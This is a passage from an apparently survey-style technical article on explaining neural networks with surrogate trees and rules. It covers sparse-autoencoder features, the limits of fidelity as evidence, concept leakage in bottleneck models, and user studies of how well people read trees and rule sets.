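The rules performed well on a lenient test. For each feature, the test used equal numbers of texts that activate the feature most strongly and random texts that do not activate it at all. It measured precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict). The test left out weak activations. Random texts also rarely resemble the active ones, so the test seldom catches a rule that is too broad. For example, a web address containing "twitter" would show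 that the simple rule about "com" is too broad, but such an address would seldom turn up in a random sample.

Such exceptions are common. In the first layer, more than a quarter of the features have a token that can block their strongest rule, and the share grows in later layers. The paper's introduction puts the first-layer figure at over a third. The blocking token occurs in only 5% to 25% of texts that match the rule, so ignoring it often does little harm on ordinary text. When Friedman and colleagues inserted a blocking token at the start of matching texts, the feature's activation fell, and it fell further with each added copy. A description based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly would miss this effect, because those texts rarely contain the blocking token.

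The rules refer directly to words only in the first layer. In later layers, they refer to other SAE features, which need descriptions of their own. The rules also do not cover the layers between attention layers, which transform each token's state separately. Finally, they assume that only one feature per token matters at a time.

### What a fully written-out rule would cost

J-Miner gives a short rule over signals, and Friedman and colleagues give a long list of rules for each signal. Nobody has combined the two. If each of the 16 variables in a weighted score needed 100 rules, the whole description would have 1,600 rules in addition to the 16 weights. A formula with five variables would need 500 rules.

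Following a single decision would take only a little less work. If four of the 16 variables are active, a reader can confirm each of them with one matching rule, but has to check that all 1,200 rules for the other 12 fail to confirm that those are inactive. In a later layer, each rule also includes two features from the layer below. If those features needed 100 rules each and none were shared, 1,600 rules would depend on another 320,000.

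These figures are only illustrative. The number 100 comes from attention features in a small, old model, while each J-Miner variable combines readings from ten layers and every token of the text. The true number could be larger, or much smaller if many rules are shared. Layer-by-layer rule extraction had the same difficulty in the 1990s.

### Sparse autoencoder features as building blocks

Better features could shorten the rules. Gao and colleagues tried SAE features in place of words. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features for each of four tasks and selected 16 of its features by the same gap in frequency. Mean fidelity was 91.7%, compared with 89.9% for the word-named variables. The SAE features did better on three tasks and worse on sentiment, where they reached 81.7%. They also have no names, so someone has to work out what each one means.

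Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They asked whether SAE features make better inputs for simple classifiers than raw activations do. They collected 113 tasks with two labels and used activations from Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the classes and fitted a weighted score to them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. To avoid favoring methods that did well by luck, they chose the best method for each task on one set of data and measured its performance on another. They then checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the available methods improved the results.

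With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Performance also did not improve with few examples or unbalanced classes. With deliberately wrong labels, an SAE classifier did no better than a weighted score on the raw activations.

SAE classifiers often did worse than the standard method when the test data differed in kind from the training data. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", the best SAE feature scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature was inactive on the French phrase. It largely detected the English words rather than the concept of a living room, so a rule that used it would also do worse on French text.

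Earlier work had found an advantage for SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by combining the features from all tokens instead of using only the last one, which raised the share of tasks where SAE classifiers beat competing methods from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the competing methods also used all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, agree that the choice of competing method matters. But they note that the studies also differ in models, data and feature selection, so this choice may not explain the whole disagreement.

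Readable rules don't need to outperform the raw activations, because a reader may accept somewhat worse performance in exchange for 16 features with clear meanings. For example, an SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset are mislabeled. A classifier on raw activations pointed to the same problem, but the single SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

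It is less certain that the network itself uses these features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some weights fixed at random values or kept close to random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a standard test of how well a few features identify a concept, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. On a test of how well a language model can describe the features, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. Among tens of thousands of directions, some may fit almost any distinction by chance. If so, a good 16-feature rule is weak evidence that the SAE found the right features. On artificial data with known features, some much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth design, which Gao and colleagues used, allows a fixed number of active features per input and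 recovered 43%.

Improved designs might do better, but progress is hard to measure. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six common tests of SAE quality and found that the one based on the 113 tasks was the most reliable, but even it did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

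The more promising results come from SAEs trained for a particular task. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) train an SAE together with a small classifier, which learns to reproduce a language model's labels from a few of the SAE's features. This pushes the information relevant to the task into those features. They kept 20 features, rebuilt the state near the end of the network from these alone, and ran the remaining layers on the result. For each of seven language models, 96% to 98% of the labels stayed the same on average. An ordinary SAE did about as well on the smaller models but preserved only 89% of the labels on the largest, an eight-billion-parameter model.

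Switching off one of these features changed the label in 10% to 18% of the texts where it was active. With a competing method that trains features specifically to affect the label, the rate was as high as 34% on some models. But that method's features were active in 39% to 62% of all texts, compared with about 9% for Le Bail and colleagues' features, and the texts that shared a feature had less in common. So far, the features that most affect the decision have not been the easiest to understand.

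## Tests of whether agreement means a faithful account

Many of the surrogates described so far are nearly as accurate as their networks, or usually give the same label. A surrogate can match its network in either way and still differ greatly from it, and the match may not last when the inputs change.

### What similar error rates imply

In Hada and colleagues' experiment, VGG16 mislabeled 6.79% of the test images and their 39-node tree mislabeled 7.90%. If the tree repeated all of the network's mistakes and added others, the two would disagree on 7.90 − 6.79 = 1.11% of the images. If they never mislabeled the same image, they would disagree on 7.90 + 6.79 = 14.69%. The tree's fidelity could therefore be anything from 85.31% to 98.89%, which is between about 36 and 470 disagreements on the 3,200 test images.

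The same calculation for other surrogates shows how much the range depends on the error rates.

| Surrogate | Network's error | Surrogate's error | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree for VGG16 | 6.79% | 7.90% | 1.11% to 14.69% |
| Tree for LeNet5 (digits) | 0.61% | 1.67% | 1.06% to 2.28% |
| Eight rules for diabetes records | 23% | 27% | 4% to 50% |

Similar error rates imply close agreement only if both classifiers are almost always right.

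As J-Miner's results showed, a surrogate can reach high fidelity just by being good at the task. Any two classifiers with the error rates of VGG16 and its tree agree on at least 85.31% of the images, even if they are unrelated. Even at 95% fidelity, the tree would repeat at most 71% of the network's mistakes. Hada and colleagues compared the tree's labels directly with the network's and found that they matched on almost all test images, so the agreement in that case is real.

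Two models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favored "yes" over "no". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much this preference changed. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a linear function of the other's. The median r² was 0.718 for the preferences but 0.451 for the effects of the deletions.

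Much of the agreement came from both models answering correctly. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but Chlenski and colleagues found values of only 0.42 and 0.35 within groups of questions that shared a correct answer. Neither model was fitted to imitate the other, so a surrogate might agree more closely with its original. But the deletion test also works for surrogates, and it is stricter than comparing labels.

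### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually measure fidelity on data from the same source as the data used to fit the surrogate. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, also tested simplified networks on other kinds of input. They worked with small transformers, the type of network used for language models, and began with sequences of brackets such as ([]){}, in which every bracket has to close in the right order.

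They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network's task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. There were three main kinds of test sequence:

- Familiar structures had the same order of opening and closing brackets as a training sequence, but different types of bracket.
- New structures had an order that did not occur in training.
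- Deeper sequences had more levels of nesting than any training sequence.

The networks were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and right about 75% of the time on deeper sequences.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one or more for each position. One simplification kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most over 1,000 training sequences. Another replaced each list with the closest of a small number of typical lists, as older methods did to extract rules from networks that read sequences. A third made the head attend to a single position instead of spreading its attention. The rest of the network stayed the same. Like a surrogate, the first two simplifications rely on sample data to determine what matters, though none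 of the results is a decision tree.

On familiar structures, a simplified version with only four directions made the same predictions as the original model almost 100% of the time. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably, although the original was still nearly always right. The familiar test sequences were short, so Friedman and colleagues tested short and long new structures separately. At the greater depths of 11 and 12, even a version with eight directions got some cases wrong that the original got right. The strongest directions seem to represent depth only coarsely, for example whether it is odd or even. This is often enough for familiar sequences, but the original also uses finer differences that the simplification discards.

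The version that attends to a single position had the opposite error. It matched the original network on every kind of test except deeper sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. An analyst who relied on it would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, among characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower for the new languages. The gap was largest for names that had already occurred in the program. Simplifying one head that helps copy such names reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in one of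 the new languages. The gap was small for spaces and common keywords, and Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the size of the gap depended on the task. Friedman and colleagues also note that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might reduce it. That would help only if the analyst had examples of the new situations, and one reason to study a network's internals is to predict its behavior when no such examples are available.

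Later work has been more encouraging about such predictions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks in which several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on new data. They could predict which rule a network would follow using only its attention patterns on familiar data. But when they disabled parts of the network, they found that some patterns that predicted a rule worked against it, so a pattern can be a reliable sign of a behavior without producing it.

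In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model would answer correctly. On unfamiliar inputs, their predictions were better when they used features that play a causal role in the model's answers than when they ignored causal roles. This supports choosing a surrogate's features by experiment and not only by correlation, although they did not test decision trees.

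### A close fit with worse predictions

When a network outputs a number instead of a label, R² can measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. *Faithful to What?* applies this measure to a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate's R² was 0.9186 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs.

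The surrogate fails to account for about 8% of the variation in the network's outputs. That 8% could contain nearly everything that makes the network better than a linear model, because the network accounts for only nine percentage points more of the variation in costs than the linear model does. According to *Faithful to What?*, the surrogate missed the nonlinear parts of the network's function. These might include an extra cost for people who both smoke and are overweight, which a weighted sum of the two facts cannot represent. The paper does not identify the actual patterns.

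This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model, which cannot represent such patterns either. The two linear models must have different weights, and if both are least-squares fits to the same data, the difference is exactly the best linear fit to the network's errors. The surrogate would then have reproduced a systematic mistake in the network, such as adding too much for each year of age.

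A second experiment used house prices in California. The network and its linear surrogate learned from homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and the test also included homes from both ends of the range. The errors below are root-mean-square errors.

| Homes by income | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
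| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell by more than half at the low end and stayed the same at the high end, but there the network became so inaccurate that the surrogate made better predictions than the network did. Stable fidelity therefore does not show that either model still works.

This is a reason not to use the surrogate to learn what determines insurance costs or house prices, but it is no objection to a surrogate meant only to describe the network.

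### A rule that mathematics can check

Researchers can rarely compare an extracted rule with the right one, because the right one is usually unknown. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub, 2026) uses a problem where the mathematics is known. A classifier has to predict whether a polynomial of degree five has one, three or five real roots, which are the points where its graph crosses zero.

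They generated 40,000 polynomials and calculated 63 features of each one. One feature looks at the graph's turning points, where it switches between rising and falling, and counts how often the height changes sign from one to the next. For example, x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x, which has five real roots, has turning points at heights of about 3.6, −1.4, 1.4 and −3.6, so the count is three.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub trained a network on all 63 features and fitted a decision tree to its outputs. The tree had a fidelity of 98.9%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the three classes, was 84.6%, compared with 87.0% for the network. The tree relied almost entirely on the number of sign changes:

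- no sign changes: one real root
- one sign change: three real roots
- two or more sign changes: five real roots

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub write that these cut-offs match the mathematics, but the last one is wrong. A polynomial with five distinct real roots has a turning point between each pair of neighboring roots, and the heights of these four points alternate between positive and negative. Five roots therefore always produce three sign changes. Two sign changes always mean three real roots, as in

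x(x − 1)(x + 1)((x − 2)² + 0.1)

The turning points of this polynomial are at heights of about 2.7, −0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so there are two sign changes. The tree assigns it five real roots, but it has only three: −1, 0 and 1. The rule for one sign change is not exact either, because a polynomial whose turning points have negative, negative, positive and positive heights has one real root.

The tree matched the network on nearly 99% of test cases with a rule that is simple, plausible and partly false. This agreement does not show whether the network makes the same mistake, because polynomials with two sign changes may be rare. Running the network on a few hundred of them would show whether it does, but Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub do not report such a test.

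The tree also reveals little about how a network would solve the problem without being given the sign-change feature. A separate network that received only the polynomial's coefficients reached 84.3% accuracy, while a tree with the same inputs reached 59.9%. Adding the sign-change feature raised the tree to 84.2%, but the similar accuracy does not show that the network had learned something like this feature by itself. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested that possibility on polynomials of degree two to four, for which exact formulas exist, by making the coefficients up to ten times larger than in training. Trees that used the exact formulas stayed at 100%, but the degree-four network's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub conclude that the networks learned approximations that depend on the training range, although they did not examine the networks' internal features.

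One group of their other features comes from Sturm's theorem, which gives the exact number of real roots, so a tree with these features should almost never be wrong. The tree reached only 62.1%, which suggests that the program calculated these features incorrectly and is a reason for some caution about the experiment.

### What the tests in a tree mean

A surrogate can combine features exactly as the network does and still mislead readers if the features are misnamed. Features are usually named from the inputs that activate them most, but this method is unreliable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated 25 single coordinates and 33 random directions. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the coordinates and 82% for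 the random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. One coordinate seemed to have three incompatible meanings, depending on which collection of texts the sentences came from. A recognizable pattern is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the network.

A feature's name can also be right but incomplete. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write new texts like the ones that activate a given SAE feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The failures were not due to poor texts, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did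 activate it.

Tian and colleagues first excluded about four-fifths of the features in their sample because they were too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened texts. Most of the remaining features passed this test. Even so, a condition labelled "mentions a harmful request" in a rule may not catch every harmful request.

### Extra information behind a name

To avoid naming features after training, some developers train a network to predict named concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. This design is called a concept bottleneck model. The final step can be a decision tree, whose tests then seem readable.

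The concept names can still be misleading because the network usually outputs a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. Two birds may both count as having black wings, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.70. If this difference correlates with species, the classifier can use it, even though it may have nothing to do with wings. Researchers call this concept leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to recognize men encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for the concept "young". The paper notes that leakage can occur even when the concept predictions are accurate.

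Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use decision trees to measure leakage. They first fit a tree to the true yes-or-no values of the concepts. All examples at a leaf have the same values for the concepts on the path to it, so these values cannot separate them further. They then try to split the leaf again using the network's probabilities for the same concepts. Any improvement must come from leakage, meaning information in the probabilities that the yes-or-no values do not contain.

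They measure the improvement in bits:

gain = H(y) − [(n₁/n) H(y₁) + (n₂/n) H(y₂)]

Here H is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how mixed they are. The leaf has n examples with labels y, and the split divides them into groups of n₁ and n₂ examples with labels y₁ and y₂. Suppose a leaf contains 50 images of sixes and 50 of eights, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the split puts 40 sixes and 10 eights in one group and 10 sixes and 40 eights in the other, each group has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, and the gain is about 0.28 bits.

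In one experiment, the concepts described the length, thickness and width of handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s as small, medium or large. The first tree had 15 paths, and the program could extend three of them. The largest gain, 0.230 bits, came from the probability that a digit was "large" in length, and it raised accuracy on that path from 44.91% to 57.70%. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo used a network that had learned concepts and labels together, the gain on the same path was 0.968 bits and the accuracy 80.65%. Joint training lets the network adjust the probabilities to help predict the label.

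The effect was even larger with all ten digits and more measurements. A classifier using only yes-or-no concepts was right 46.31% of the time. Joint training with probabilities raised this to 98.17%, while the accuracy of the concepts themselves fell from 89.94% to 83.38%. So more than half of the final accuracy came from information that the yes-or-no concepts did not provide.

Some of that information is about the concepts themselves. A "large" digit may be slightly or extremely long, and the probability may reflect how long it is. This method counts such finer information about length as leakage, along with unrelated information. It therefore shows where the yes-or-no reading of a test is incomplete, but not what else the test responds to.

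Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two other scores. One measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The other measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four designs. The design with the lowest leakage scores, both close to zero, predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the decision.

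In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) also argues for allowing some leakage, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. For example, a model without "scales" among its concepts can't reliably recognize reptiles unless the missing information reaches the label in some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such leakage harmless if correcting wrong concepts still improves the model's predictions, and proposes training the model to predict well when all its concepts are correct.

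Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that this training is not enough. They used pictures of 200 bird species, with 50 concepts per model, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With the proposed training, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. An extra penalty for harmful corrections during training reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but users are much more likely to correct a few concepts than all 50. If a feature meant only what its name suggests, replacing a wrong value with the right one should seldom make the prediction worse.

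### Explaining only the imitation

Critics object that explaining a surrogate's tests and weights explains only the surrogate, not the model it imitates. The same problem also arises when engineers fit surrogates to slow computer simulations. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that explanations of these surrogates often describe the surrogate's errors rather than the simulated system.

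An exact translation avoids the objection for questions about outputs. Answering it for a surrogate requires further evidence about the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other. Fidelity is evidence of the first kind, so it supports the claim that the surrogate predicts the network's output on similar inputs, but not that the network relies on the features the surrogate uses.

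An analyst can use the surrogate to predict the effect of switching off certain features, and then switch them off in the network, as Hada and colleagues did with VGG16. If the prediction comes true, the features influence the output, at least under that kind of change. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not show these are the only features responsible.

A failed prediction can be misleading too. The three-input neuron from the beginning fires when A and B are 1 and C is 0, and it still fires if only one of A and B is switched off. Switching off one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. Keeping A and switching off B would suggest that the neuron needs only A. This is one reason different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports.

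The account that scores better on such a test may not be the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits, which are small parts of a network meant to perform a task by themselves. In some pairs of equal size, the circuit with the better faithfulness score performed worse on new inputs. For one method of finding circuits, that circuit did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points in such pairs when the experimenters set the rest of the network to zero.

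Testing a surrogate on inputs from a new source can show whether it works only on familiar cases. These inputs should include cases where the surrogate's rule makes a clear prediction that could turn out wrong, such as polynomials with two sign changes. A surrogate that passes one such test may still fail the next. For example, the single-position version of the bracket network matched the original on new structures but not on deeper ones. Averages can also hide failures on individual inputs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes for circuits, so it helps to report the worst groups of inputs separately.

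A surrogate's agreement with the network on the network's mistakes is better evidence of imitation than their overall agreement. The test is most informative when there are many possible labels, because two classifiers are then less likely to choose the same wrong label by chance. But accurate networks make few mistakes, so the estimate may be imprecise. Shared mistakes can also have an outside cause, such as a blurred image or a wrong label in the training data. They therefore show that the surrogate predicts the network's errors, but not that both make them for the same reason.

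An analyst can refit the surrogate with different random starting points or data samples, or use a different kind of surrogate. If a feature appears in only one of ten equally good fits, there is little reason to think that the network depends on it. Disagreement between the fits is not always a problem, because trees with different tests can compute the same function, so it is better to compare their outputs on many inputs before comparing their tests. Agreement between the fits shows that the result does not depend on chance, but they may all share the same error if they use the same features and similar data.

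## Studies of how well people can use trees and rules

A tree can match its network closely and still be hard for people to use. How hard depends on what they have to do with it:

- To follow one decision, a reader takes a given input down a single path to its label.
- To predict a system's behavior, a reader also has to work out which conditions hold in the situation at hand.
- To find a fault, a reader has to notice a test that makes no sense, which takes knowledge of the subject.
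- To judge a general property, such as whether a car's controller can ever cause a crash, a reader has to consider every path.

Few of the experiments with readers used trees taken from neural networks. Most used rules from other sources, but the conditions in those rules look much the same to a reader.

### Predicting a car's next move

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, recruited 231 people online and showed them videos of a simulated car on a highway. After each of four short clips, participants chose the car's next actions from five options. They then repeated the task, each with an explanation of the car's rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, an ordinary text description, a simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements.

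People made the best predictions with the tree. They got an estimated 1.1 more of the four answers right than people with the ordinary text, and 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. Participants found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, but they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Asking people which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps them.

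The advantage of trees also depended on the reader. People with little experience of computing predicted the car's actions better with the simplified text than with the tree, so developers who test a tree on their colleagues may overestimate how much it will help anyone else. The trees were small, with at most 15 nodes, and described the traffic in ordinary words.

### Trees compared with lists, rule sets and tables

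Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compared trees with two kinds of rules in a study of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The model to be explained was a random forest that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. The researchers extracted a 31-node tree from it, using a method that generates new inputs for each node, much as TREPAN does. For comparison, they fitted a rule list, in which the first rule that matches a patient determines the label.

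The students answered five questions about each, such as how it would classify a certain patient, or which patients a program to quit smoking should target. They were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the list. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree. A rule in a list applies only if all the earlier rules have failed, so the reader has to remember those failures, whereas the path through a tree shows them.

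An unordered rule set avoids this difficulty. In a second comparison, Bastani and colleagues used a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The students answered three questions about a 15-node tree and a rule set, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. In both comparisons, the researchers had to adapt the questions to each format, so the wording could account for part of any difference.

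Earlier studies differ on which format is best. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues tested decision tables, trees and rules for credit applications on 51 non-experts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019) reports that tables did best on a combination of accuracy, speed and confidence. It also summarizes two other studies that found trees easier to interpret than rules, but those studies tested experts, and one measured only how understandable people thought the models were.

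The best format may also depend on the direction of the question. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) mentions a study in which structured text beat both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. A tree makes it easy to go from an input to a label, but to go from a label back to its conditions, a reader has to find every leaf with that label and trace each path upward.

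Layout also affects reading speed, even when the rules stay the same. In an online experiment, Yuan and colleagues placed each feature in its own column, so readers could compare conditions by looking down the page. This made reading much faster without lowering accuracy. Replacing symbols with small graphics had a smaller effect. Tables already have such columns, which could explain part of their advantage in the credit study.

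### Judging whether rules guarantee a result

People did much worse when they had to judge a general property. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people with rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over a period of time. The rules limited how a blue robot could move in a game on a grid. To win, the robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting too close to any of the stationary red robots. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, whether they allowed a plan that loses, or whether no plan could satisfy them.

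Each participant judged 30 cases, some shown as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. The average accuracy was 45%. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time.

The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the text. The text contained no unfamiliar symbols, so these were probably not the main obstacle. Participants usually judged valid rules correctly, but they also usually accepted rules that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety check, wrongly accepting a rule is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because it overlooks the failures that the check is supposed to find.

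Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The thirteen who described themselves as familiar with these methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

In an earlier experiment that Siu and colleagues reanalyzed, participants only had to say whether one sequence of events obeyed a rule. They did better than the people who had to consider all possible plans. The comparison is loose because the earlier experiment's questions had only two possible answers and all its participants already knew the logic.

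Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's judgment by making them work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a simpler version of the game with only two answers, "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They needed three paths that obeyed the rules and won to answer "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked whether each path obeyed the rules. A third group drew nothing.

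| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with check | 67% | 40 minutes |

The exercise roughly doubled the time people took without a clear benefit, since the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without the check, 34% of the paths that people drew broke the rules. But understanding the rules was not enough to judge them correctly. When the rules were invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed them. Three winning paths cannot prove that the rules guarantee a win, and looking for them may distract people from a path that loses. One participant instead imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing paths or having a program display them.

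These games are harder than most questions about a classifier, because the rules cover a sequence of moves instead of one decision. Some general properties are also much easier to see. One question in the pole-and-cart experiment was whether the controller's action depended on the cart's position, which in theory it should not. For each question about that controller, most students gave the correct answer. For this one, they mainly had to notice that the position appeared in the tree, whereas the players of the grid game had to search through combinations of moves. A program can do such a search on an exact translation, so there is little reason to leave it to a reader.

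### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of rule sets in several ways. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a suggestion right or wrong.

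One type of complexity was the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. Some rule sets defined each concept separately and referred to it by name, while others wrote out the full combination each time. The figures below are estimates of the extra time people needed to answer correctly.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
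| One more item in each rule's result | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Concepts named separately instead of written out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Question about a changed fact instead of a prediction | 8.6 to 21.0 seconds | 13.7 to 19.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed people most. Repetition had no statistically significant effect, and size had a significant effect for only one of the two topics. That topic was meals according to the article's text, but the figures in its table suggest it was medicines.

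None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on size, the odds of a correct answer were about 76% to 82% lower for questions about a changed fact than for predictions. Someone who got 90% of the predictions right would get about 62% to 69% of the changed-fact questions right. Such questions matter in practice, for example when an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have changed a decision.

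Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analyzed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with logic. They also wrote only one rule set for each combination of settings, so some differences may reflect those particular rules.

The delay from named concepts is relevant to trees that test a network's features. If each feature has a name and a separate description, the reader has to look up the description, as participants did with the aliens' rules. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help by shortening the rules. They note that names might still help when the concepts are familiar or occur more often. But the concepts in their experiment had exact definitions, which a network's features usually lack.

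Size is a less reliable predictor of how well people can use a model when the format also changes. The graduate students did better with a large tree than with a much smaller rule list. In the grid game, neither the length nor the nesting depth of the rules significantly affected accuracy, but those rules were all fairly short, and other difficulties may have hidden any effect.

### Trees that readers can change

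In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a model better if they can rewrite its rules. They trained neural networks to predict income, house prices and heart disease from four or five named inputs, such as age and cholesterol, and recruited 43 people through a university mailing list. One group could only read a tree fitted to the network. Another could edit the rules by hand, and a third could also ask an AI tool to improve their edits. The system turned the edited rules back into a network.

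For each case, participants predicted the model's answer first without the tree and then with it. The table shows how often they were right.

| Task | Reading only | Editing by hand | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

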